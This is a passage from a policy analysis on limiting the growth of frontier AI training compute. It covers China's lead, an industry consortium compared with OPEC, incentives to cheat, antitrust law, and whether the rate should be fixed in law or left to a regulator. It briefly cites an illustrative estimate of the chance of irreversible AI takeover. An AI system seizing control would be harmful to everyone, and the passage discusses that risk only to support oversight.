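These figures are rough because the lead depends on algorithms as well as compute, but China's growth rate matters more than the choice between 1.58 and 2. With controls that kept Chinese compute growing slowly, a domestic limit could last years instead of months before China caught up. This is one reason people who want the United States to slow down often also want stricter export controls. In his November essay, Amodei supports three bills on export controls, according to Mowshowitz, and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

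An American slowdown would also slow China, which is why the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is longer than the lead. The group believes that much of China's progress comes from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and from algorithms that Americans discovered.

The risk of theft also complicates the comparison. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if a company raced ahead, China might steal its best model soon after it was finished. The AI Futures Project suggests that slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous stage. This is plausible only if the companies use the time to improve security, which a growth allowance would not make them do.

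The value of a delay of about a year depends on what people could do with it. Amodei wrote in a September essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, so a purely domestic limit might provide only the lower end of that range. In an illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, racing at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation that kept the United States ahead of China would reduce it to about 40%. The group is very uncertain about these numbers. If they are roughly right, a domestic limit would be well worth imposing but would still leave the danger extremely high.

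Letting the Commerce Department raise the growth factor again if China came too close would help protect the lead, but it would also give developers an easy way to attack the limit, since they could claim at any time that China was catching up. Congress could make such claims harder to exploit by stating how small the lead must get before the factor can rise, and by requiring an estimate from the intelligence agencies before the department acts.

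## Could AI developers agree on a rate among themselves?

Frontier developers could form a consortium that sets one growth factor for all its members. They would agree on a baseline, let auditors check their training runs, and meet to revise the factor whenever they thought it necessary.

Few companies would have to join an agreement. The six that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 include most of the American developers near the frontier. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. These companies also know how much compute their past runs used and how much they plan to use next, so they could set an accurate baseline and update the counting rules as soon as training methods changed.

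A consortium could also act quickly because it wouldn't need a new law. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12, 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

Amodei believes that companies can push one another towards safer behaviour, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work well for practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to work for a limit on training compute, since many researchers want to work on the most capable models.

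A consortium of American companies would leave out Chinese developers and let the companies with the most to gain choose the limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his company is winning.

### How OPEC shares out a limit

The closest model is the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), though its members are governments. OPEC dates from 1960 and has set formal production quotas since 1982. It decides by consensus, so each member has a veto. Since 2016 it has coordinated with Russia and other producers in a larger group, OPEC+.

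OPEC+ usually gives each country a baseline and cuts production by a percentage of it. In April 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for oil, most members agreed to produce about 23% less than their baselines. Saudi Arabia and Russia each had a baseline of 11 million barrels a day, so each could produce about 8.5 million. A higher baseline means a higher quota at every later meeting, so members fight over baselines as much as over the cuts.

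In July 2021 the United Arab Emirates blocked an OPEC+ deal until the other members raised its production baseline from about 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq and Kuwait got higher baselines too. Angola left OPEC at the end of 2023 after a dispute over its quota.

The UAE followed on May 1, 2026, after 59 years as a member. It said it wanted to prioritize expanding its production capacity (Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*). OPEC's share of world crude production could fall from 35% to 31% as a result, based on US government figures (Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026)).

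By September the UAE was pumping 470,000 barrels a day more than its old quota would have allowed, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). Analysts disagree about how much of the increase came from leaving OPEC and how much from the country's willingness to take risks during the Iran war. They also disagree about the size of the increase. OPEC's figure for the UAE's September output is 3.9 million barrels a day and the International Energy Agency's is 4.4 million, a difference about as large as the supposed excess over the quota. The state oil company disputes the data. Outside estimates of training compute are even less reliable than these estimates of oil output.

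OPEC+ tried to settle the argument over baselines by hiring consultants to measure how much each member could produce. It had planned to use their findings to help set 2027 quotas at its meeting on November 29, 2026. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq held up the plan. Iraq considers the consultants' estimate of its capacity, 4.9 million barrels a day, too low, and has warned that it may leave OPEC+ if its quota does not rise. Kazakhstan also disputes its figure. OPEC+ put off the decision until June 2027 unless market conditions allow an earlier one. In the meantime it is keeping its targets, which have not changed since September (Associated Press, *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets*, 2026).

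If an AI consortium based its members' limits on their capacity, they would likewise have a reason to overstate how much compute they could use, or to build data centres early to claim a higher limit.

Saudi Arabia has often made the largest cuts because it can change its production more easily than other OPEC members. In the early 1980s it kept cutting while other members exceeded their quotas, and its output fell from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 3 million. In 1985, after four years of cuts, it gave up and raised production, and the price of oil fell by more than half. An AI developer that slowed down more than its rivals to save an agreement would lose its place at the frontier, so it would probably give up sooner than Saudi Arabia did.

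### Did the quotas change anything?

In *Does OPEC Matter?*, an exchange with Michael Levi, the political scientist Jeff Colgan defends his claim that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel. Between 1982 and 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time. Its nine principal members produced an average of 10% more than their quotas, or about 1.8 million extra barrels a day.

Colgan then tested whether the quotas had changed behaviour despite the cheating. Changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in those nine members' production. Countries increased production about as fast after joining OPEC as before. Colgan also compared 42 oil-producing countries over three decades and found no significant difference between members and non-members in how fast they used up their oil, after accounting for differences such as investment risk and the size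 of their reserves.

The cheating is the weakest part of this evidence, because OPEC could set quotas low, expecting members to exceed them. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary makes this point but describes the weak link between quotas and monthly production as more persuasive. It also notes that Colgan does not deny that Saudi Arabia can affect prices on its own.

Compliance has sometimes looked better since then. In 2017 and 2018, OPEC+ reported that its members had cut more than they promised, but much of the extra reduction came from the collapse of Venezuela's oil industry. In a later analysis, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still found that members cheat and nobody enforces the quotas. It also found that a large cut announced in late 2022 had no obvious effect on prices.

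For a compute limit, a 10% overshoot would be tolerable, since it equals about two and a half months of permitted growth at a factor of 1.58. Colgan's other complaint, that OPEC's targets are too easy, is more worrying. In the Watson Institute's *OPEC at 60* (2020), Colgan says OPEC "sets easy targets and still often fails to meet them". If every developer has a veto, the consortium will probably choose a growth factor that even its fastest-growing member can accept. Members might then comply perfectly with a factor of 4 or 5 while hardly slowing down.

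OPEC members also have a stronger financial reason to cooperate than members of a compute consortium would. When OPEC members hold back oil, the price rises and they all earn more. AI developers would save money on training, but their main benefit would be a lower risk of disaster, which they would share with everyone else.

OPEC's founders modeled it on the Texas Railroad Commission. From the 1930s to the early 1970s, this elected state body limited how much oil Texan producers could pump. Producers had to obey, and from 1935 a federal law banned them from shipping illegally produced oil across state lines. The OPEC countries copied the quotas but had no government above them to enforce the limits.

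### When cheating pays

A simple model shows what would hold a consortium together without enforcement. Suppose two developers agree to limit their training compute. In each period, a developer gets a payoff of 3 if both comply and 5 if it cheats while the other complies. Once the other developer discovers the cheating, the agreement ends permanently and each gets 1 per period.

Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with the present one, and let k be the number of periods before the other developer detects the cheating. Complying forever is worth

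3 / (1 − d)

and cheating is worth

[5(1 − d^k) + d^k] / (1 − d).

Complying is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, which means

d^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the other developer detects cheating after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If detection takes two periods, d must be at least 0.71, because the cheating developer gets the higher payoff for longer and is punished later.

The value of d depends partly on how likely the agreement is to survive. Suppose each period is one quarter, and a developer sees a 20% chance each quarter that the agreement will end even if it complies, perhaps because a Chinese company catches up. Then d is at most 0.8, and the developer will comply only if the others would detect a violation within three quarters. If the chance is 30%, they would have to detect it within one quarter.

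This model assumes that the others can punish a cheat. In AI, the winner might end the race for good. A developer that secretly trained a much larger model could use it to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up, and it would then have little to fear from the collapse of the agreement. Let p be the chance that this happens before the others find out, and suppose the winner gets 5 in every later period. The condition becomes

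d^k ≥ 0.5 / (1 − p).

| Periods before detection | Minimum d if cheating cannot win for good | Minimum d with a 25% chance of winning | Minimum d with a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

If the chance reaches 50%, any developer that values the future even slightly less than the present is better off cheating, however quickly the others detect it. The temptation would therefore be greatest just as AI became able to automate AI research, which is when people who favour pacing most want a limit to hold.

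The payoffs might favor the agreement more than this. If a developer thinks an unrestrained race would probably be a disaster for it too, its payoff after the agreement collapses could be −3 instead of 1, which would lower the threshold for d^k in the original model from 0.5 to 0.25. But a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals may decide that winning is the safest outcome. Amodei says that his "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he also insists that authoritarian states must not get there first.

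An agreement that holds one year might also fail the next. Volkmar's *testing quotas* models OPEC as a group of self-interested players and estimates the market they face, because world demand and other producers' supply keep changing. For AI developers, a new algorithm or competitor could change the payoffs within months.

The speed of detection is what a consortium could improve most. An outside evaluator working at a company might notice a forbidden run within weeks, while competitors might learn about it only when the company released the model, if it ever did. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but they would help a consortium only if they could see a company's compute records and report violations to its rivals.

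### Why the agreement might be illegal

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much they will produce. In the United States, courts treat a plain agreement to restrict output much like price-fixing under the Sherman Act and condemn it without considering whether it had benefits. Companies can face large fines, executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Courts also won't enforce an illegal contract, so a consortium of developers could not rely on penalties its members had promised to pay.

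European law is, if anything, more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers who agreed to limit compute growth would have a better motive, but they too would be agreeing to hold back a technology.

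A safety motive may not help AI developers much in an American court. In 1978 an engineers' association told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and AI developers would have to make a very similar argument.

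Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California on September 18, 2026, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the public replies to Amodei's September essay. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. The case may well fail, since agreeing with an essay is very different from agreeing on a limit, but a signed agreement on a growth factor would be much better evidence.

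Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for a waiver before they begin. The first responses from Washington were hostile. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out supporting an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration also rejected a broader request, made to Congress and regulators, to let companies slow down together.

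Competition lawyers are somewhat more open to cooperation. Most of the experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably true of sharing test methods or warnings about attacks. A shared ceiling on training compute would be much harder to defend under antitrust law, and every way of making it lawful involves a government.

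| Route | What it could offer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A new exemption from Congress | Protection from both the government and private lawsuits | Strong opposition and a slow process |
| A Justice Department business review letter | A statement that the department does not intend to sue | Customers could still sue |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | The administration has to sponsor the agreement, and the law mainly aims to expand production |
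| A limit that a US state adopts and actively supervises | Immunity from federal antitrust law | Congress could override the state |
| The exception in Article 101 of the EU treaty | Permission if the benefits outweigh the harm and consumers get a fair share | The companies would have to prove that the limit was indispensable |

The last two routes have precedents. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California scheme that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to support prices, because the state itself had imposed the restriction. In 1999 the European Commission let manufacturers agree to stop making the least efficient washing machines, because buyers would save on electricity and everyone would benefit from less pollution. A developer could make a similar argument about catastrophic risk, but would find the benefit much harder to quantify.

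An American consortium would also need government help to bind a company that refused to join. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set working hours for the whole industry, because it gave private companies power over their competitors. Congress then let producers propose minimum prices, subject to approval by a public commission, and the court upheld that system in 1940. AI developers could likewise propose a growth factor to a public commission. The commission would set the rate, but the developers would still influence it by drafting the proposal.

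### What developers have done so far

The leading developers already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It supports safety research, develops good practice, and helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. It could be a good place to agree on how to count training compute. But its remit does not include limiting its members' compute use, and it was not designed to punish members.

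The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Six companies signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the world's largest data centres, did not.

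The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

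None of these commitments slows the growth of training compute. The auditors could still help a consortium if the companies let them record the size of each training run. The White House task force that negotiated the deadlines would be an obvious supervisor, but Ferguson is one of its vice chairs.

Anthropic has gone further on its own. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights from theft and improve its alignment work. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic is also testing its own 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law.

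In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that a short wait before every new AI model would slow AI progress more than a single longer delay to one training run.

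The delay may still have been worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to secure its models, and it shows that a leading developer will accept some loss of speed without being forced to. A strict growth allowance would slow a developer much more. On the present trend, the largest training run grows by about 20% in six weeks. A developer limited to 1.58-fold growth over a year would end that year more than eight months behind the trend.

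## Should the rate be fixed in law or left to a body's judgement?

Lawmakers who create a body to set the rate have to decide how much freedom to give it. They could write the growth factor into the law (a fixed rule) or let the body choose it (delegated discretion). Governments negotiating a treaty would face the same choice with an international agency. Economists have debated rules and discretion since at least the 1930s, mostly with central banks in mind. Their best-known modern argument for fixed rules dates from 1977 and applies even to a competent and honest body.

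### Why a sensible promise is hard to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that always chooses the best policy for the current situation can end up with a worse result than if it had followed a rule, even if everyone shares its goals and it knows exactly what its policies will do. This happens because people act today on what they expect the government to do later.

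One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never build levees there, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then build the levees. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same idea to bank regulation and taxes.

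Data centres could undermine a compute limit in the same way. If a regulator promises to raise the ceiling slowly, a developer that doubts the promise may build for faster growth. Once the developer's chips are idle and its lenders are anxious, the regulator will find it harder to refuse a faster increase. Because there are only a few frontier developers, any of them could also overbuild on purpose to put pressure on the regulator.

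Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the argument into a simple model of inflation. The version below adapts it to training compute and is only an illustration. Let x be the permitted growth above the safe rate, and let e be the excess that developers expected when they built their data centres. The loss to society is

loss = (a/2)x² − b(x − e)

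The first part is the danger from growing too fast, which rises ever more steeply with x. The second part is the benefit of growth beyond what developers had built for, or the cost of idle chips if growth falls short of what they expected.

A body with full discretion takes developers' expectation of x, e, as given, because the data centres already exist. It raises x until the extra danger from raising it further, ax, equals the extra benefit, b, so x = b/a. Developers can work this out in advance, so e = b/a too. The second part of the loss is then zero, leaving a loss of b²/(2a). If a binding rule sets x = 0 and developers believe it, the loss is zero.

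Take a = 2, b = 1 and a safe growth factor of 1.58.

| What developers expected | What the body does | Growth factor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe rate | Keeps its promise | 1.58 | 0 |
| The safe rate | Breaks its promise | 2.08 | −0.25 |
| Faster growth | Gives in | 2.08 | 0.25 |
| Faster growth | Holds firm | 1.58 | 0.5 |

Even a well-meaning body is tempted to break its promise, because breaking it once leaves society better off than keeping it. But developers who foresee this will build for a growth factor of 2.08. The body then faces a loss of 0.25 if it gives in and 0.5 if it holds firm, so a strict regulator that nobody believes does worst of all. If the body gives in every year for five years, the ceiling ends up four times as high as the safe one, and society has gained nothing in return for the danger.

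A body might keep its promise to protect its reputation. Barro and Gordon consider a simple punishment, in which people expect the worst for one period after a broken promise and then trust the government again. In the illustration, breaking the promise gains 0.25 now and costs 0.25 in the next period. A body that values the next period even slightly less than the present will therefore break it. It could still keep a looser promise:

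x = (b/a)(1 − d)/(1 + d)

The weight the body gives to the next period is d. If d is 0.9, the body can credibly promise an excess of about 0.03, which is close to the ideal. If d is 0.5, the best it can credibly promise is about 0.17. An official who might lose the job after the next election probably has a d closer to 0.5.

Lawmakers could also leave the rate to an official who is unusually cautious about the danger. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argues that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about controlling inflation than society does. In the compute example, an official who gave the danger four times its proper weight would choose an excess of only 0.125, and the loss would fall from 0.25 to about 0.016. Such an official responds badly to large shocks, so Rogoff finds that the ideal official gives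 the target a large but finite extra weight.

### Where compute differs from inflation

Inflation brings little benefit once everyone expects it, whereas expected progress in AI still produces medicines and better software. To include this in the model, suppose each unit of growth is worth k even when developers expect it. The best promise is then x = k/a instead of zero, and a body with discretion chooses x = (b + k)/a. The difference between the two losses is still b²/2a, so a binding promise is worth as much as before. But people will disagree about k, and therefore about what to promise.

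A compute regulator's mistakes may also be harder to correct than a central bank's. A central bank that lets inflation rise can see the result within months and raise interest rates, but a regulator that lets training compute grow too fast might get no clear warning before a catastrophe. Fear of losing its reputation would do little to restrain the regulator if the worst outcome happens only once.

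Some central bankers doubt that the temptation exists. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote that he had never felt it there. That is a reasonable objection to the theory as an account of central banks, many of which brought inflation down in the 1980s and 1990s without a fixed rule. A compute regulator would probably face more pressure, because a handful of companies would have billions of dollars at stake in the limit and the president might also want faster growth.

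The largest difference is that nobody knows the safe rate, and it changes.

### The case for discretion

The effect of a fixed limit on compute growth depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a compute growth factor of 1.58 a year allows effective compute to grow fourfold a year. If efficiency doubles every six months, the same factor allows more than sixfold growth, and if it doubles every 18 months, only 2.5-fold. A legislature that wrote 1.58 into law could therefore get a much looser or stricter limit than it intended.

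New evidence could also make the number wrong. A new method might let developers build dangerous models with small training runs, which would make the ceiling pointless. Or researchers might find a reliable way to control very capable models, in which case the ceiling would needlessly delay useful work. Legislatures are often slow to correct numbers fixed in law. The US federal petrol tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, although inflation has removed more than half of its value.

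The compute example can show when discretion is worth having. Suppose the safe factor is either 1.08 or 2.08, with equal chances, and the body learns which only after developers have built. A fixed factor of 1.58 is wrong by 0.5 either way. A body with full discretion adjusts the factor to what it learns, but still adds its usual 0.5 to the safe level. The law could also let the body choose any factor up to a cap of 2.08.

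| Design | Factor if 1.08 is safe | Factor if 2.08 is safe | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Full discretion | 1.58 | 2.58 | 0.25 |
| Discretion under a cap | 1.58 | 2.08 | 0.125 |

(Developers' expectations are right on average, so the gains and losses from surprises cancel out.)

The cap halves the loss because it stops the body from overshooting after good news but lets it respond to bad news. If uncertainty were smaller, so that the safe factor could differ from 1.58 by only 0.2 in either direction, the fixed rule would lose 0.04 on average, and any discretion would increase that loss.

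Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar result in a much more general model, in which the central bank knows things about the economy that the public does not. The legislature does best to cap inflation and leave the bank free below the cap. The bank should have less freedom as the temptation to inflate grows relative to the importance of its private information, and none if the temptation is severe and the information unimportant.

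How much discretion the rate-setter should have depends on how much it knows that it cannot publish. A compute regulator would see unreleased test results, developers' plans and perhaps intelligence on China, which it could not easily put into a public formula, and that is a good reason to give it some discretion. But it would also be strongly tempted to set the rate too high, so the cap on the rate should be firm.

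### A fixed factor, a formula or a band

A growth factor fixed in law is the simplest design. Developers know the ceiling years ahead and can plan for it, and nobody has to trust an agency's judgement. But the legislature can later change the limit it set. In 1985 the US Congress set a maximum budget deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. It loosened the targets in 1987 and replaced them in 1990. A fixed compute factor would be secure only because laws are hard to pass, and the same difficulty would make a badly chosen factor hard to correct.

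A formula adjusts the factor without anyone exercising judgement. Barro (1982), in *Inflationary Finance Under Discretion and Rules*, distinguishes simple rules from fully contingent ones, which specify a response to every circumstance. Nobody could write a fully contingent rule for AI, but a formula could respond to one or two things that regulators can measure. For example, suppose a government wants the effective scale of training to grow no more than fourfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of h, the permitted compute factor is

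g = 4 / h

If efficiency doubles every nine months, it grows by a factor (h) of about 2.5 a year, and the ceiling rises by a factor (g) of about 1.6 a year. If efficiency doubles every year, h and g are both 2. If it doubles every six months, h is 4 and g is 1, so the ceiling stops rising.

The weak point is measuring h. If regulators believed that efficiency was doubling every nine months when it was really doubling every six, they would permit effective growth of more than sixfold a year while thinking it was fourfold. Whoever estimates h effectively sets the rate, so the law should not leave the estimate to developers. The formula may also be faulty. In 1972 Congress tied Social Security pensions to inflation with a formula that counted inflation twice for future retirees, and it had to pass another law in 1977 to fix the error.

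Some formulas need less measurement. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, which would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research, depends only on dates. The group says people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. A formula can therefore help people with different forecasts agree on a law, which is harder with a fixed number. Lawmakers could also tie the factor to safety results.

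With a band, the law sets a minimum and maximum annual growth factor, and a body chooses the factor between them. The width of the band matters because growth compounds. With a band from 1.3 to 2.5, the ceiling after five years could be anywhere from about four to 98 times its starting level. With a band from 1.4 to 1.8, it could be from about five to 19 times. Lawmakers could also limit the total increase over five years, so that the body could permit more growth in one year only by permitting less in another.

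The top of the band is the main safeguard against temptation, because the temptation is nearly always to raise the rate. The bottom mainly reassures developers that a hostile regulator could not stop all growth, and a bill may not pass without that reassurance. A minimum rate could be dangerous in an emergency, so the law would need a separate power to halt a particular training run or model.

| | Fixed factor | Formula | Band |
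|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rate | The legislature | Whoever measures the inputs, indirectly | The body, within limits |
| Response to new evidence | Slow | Automatic, but only to what the formula includes | Fast, within limits |
| Main danger | The number goes out of date, or the legislature gives in | Biased measurements | The body stays at the top of the band |
| Legal risk from delegation | Lowest | Low | Higher, but manageable |

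For training compute, the best option is probably for the law to set a range with a firm upper limit and let the body choose the rate within it. The safe rate is too uncertain to fix as a single number in law, and no single measurement captures enough of the danger for a formula to set the rate alone. The body could publish a formula as its normal guide and explain any departure from it. This would help developers plan and make it easier to see when the body had given in to pressure.

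American tariffs in April 2025 showed how unpredictable a rate can become when the law sets no band for it. Less than a week after imposing new tariffs, President Trump raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and the next day to 125%. He relied on a 1977 emergency law that set no limits on tariffs because it did not mention them.

### What American courts would allow

Three legal doctrines limit how Congress can let an agency choose a growth factor. One is the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress cannot give away its power to make laws. This limit is weak in practice, as the Supreme Court last struck down a law for giving a government agency too much power in 1935.

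The latest important case concerns a rate that an agency recalculates every three months. American telephone companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the share, which was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022. An advocacy group argued that Congress had to put a numerical limit on it. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). They held that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency has to pursue and the limits of its authority, but that those limits need not be numerical. The law required contributions to be "sufficient" for the subsidies, which the majority read to mean that the FCC could raise neither less nor more than the programmes needed.

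The majority also pointed out that a numerical limit can leave an agency with almost boundless power if the number is high enough. A law empowering a compute regulator would therefore be weaker with only a band than with only a clear purpose, and Congress would be safest including both. A 1922 tariff law is a close precedent. It told the president to adjust duties to equal the difference between foreign and American production costs, but by no more than 50%. The Supreme Court upheld that combination of a formula and a band in 1928.

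In *Consumers' Research*, the justices also accepted standards that change with technology, which would help a compute regulator whose counting rules need regular updates. They allowed a private company to prepare the figures for the FCC's rate because the FCC can revise those figures and makes the final decision. Outside auditors could prepare the figures for a growth factor on the same terms.

An independent commission might be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, suggested that broad delegations to independent agencies raise greater constitutional concerns, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. Three justices dissented. If Kavanaugh joined them in a case about an independent compute regulator, the regulator's opponents would need only one more vote for a majority.

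The major questions doctrine is a greater risk. Under it, judges should not read a vague law as giving the executive a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting electricity generation away from coal under an old provision of the Clean Air Act. A president who tried to cap training compute under an existing emergency law would face the same objection.

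The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) made such an attempt look even less promising. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports under the 1977 emergency law did not include tariffs. Only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now appears "more tenuous". A weaker doctrine may not help a compute regulator much, since vague wording failed under both approaches. The three justices who used the doctrine also refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, the two justifications a president would most likely give for a compute limit.

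Losing such a case late could be worse than never having had the limit. The government can at least refund the more than $200 billion in tariffs it had collected before the court ruled against them. But if a court struck down a compute ceiling after three years, developers could immediately use all the chips they had accumulated under it.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies in interpreting statutes, but Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check only whether the agency stayed within that authority and reasoned properly. If a compute law authorized the regulator to define training compute by rule, the regulator could therefore decide how to count fine-tuning, a question that would otherwise go to a judge if the law didn't address it.

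If an international agency changed a compute growth factor, an American regulator would need authority from Congress to adopt the new figure. This follows from a 2006 ruling on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A federal appeals court in Washington held that decisions countries made under the treaty after the United States had ratified it were not law that American courts could enforce, partly because treating them as law might delegate legislative power to an international body.

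### The Meroni doctrine in the European Union

The European Union has traditionally been stricter about delegating discretion. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let private bodies run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charges it had to pay under the scheme. In 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, subject to its supervision, but not wide discretion over economic policy.

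Later judges relaxed this for public agencies. In 2014 the court upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. It found the regulator's discretion limited enough because the law set out when the regulator could act, what it had to consider and whom it had to consult. An EU agency could probably apply a compute formula on the same basis. Letting the agency choose freely between 1.4 and 1.8 would be legally riskier, because it would have to weigh economic benefits against danger.

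Lawmakers could avoid most of the problem by giving the final decision to the Commission. The EU did something similar for failing banks. A specialised board draws up the plan for closing or rescuing a bank, but the plan takes effect only if neither the Commission nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within 24 hours. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Meroni doctrine would not be the main obstacle to the Office setting the rate. The main obstacle would be the EU treaty's requirement that the legislature settle the essential elements itself, which would surely include whether a ceiling exists and probably the highest factor the Commission could choose. The Commission could then set the factor within those limits, unless the European Parliament or the Council objected.

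### Wording that could survive

The SAFE AI Act's clause on "bounds on the rate of growth" and on "inputs" is already far more explicit than the law in the tariff case, but it gives no standard for choosing the bounds. A stronger American provision might read as follows:

> Each year the Secretary shall set by rule the factor by which the maximum training compute for a frontier model may rise. The factor shall be the highest that the Secretary finds compatible with preventing catastrophic harm, as this Act defines it, with an adequate margin of safety. It shall be no lower than 1 and no higher than 2.

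The first sentence grants the power explicitly, which satisfies the major questions doctrine. "The highest" factor compatible with safety works like "sufficient" in the FCC case, because the Secretary could not choose a factor that was dangerous or needlessly strict. The phrase about a margin of safety comes from the Clean Air Act. In 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law's instruction to set air quality standards that protect public health, although the instruction gave the agency no number. The upper limit of 2 is meant more to stop the Secretary from giving in to the temptation to set a higher factor than to protect the law in court.

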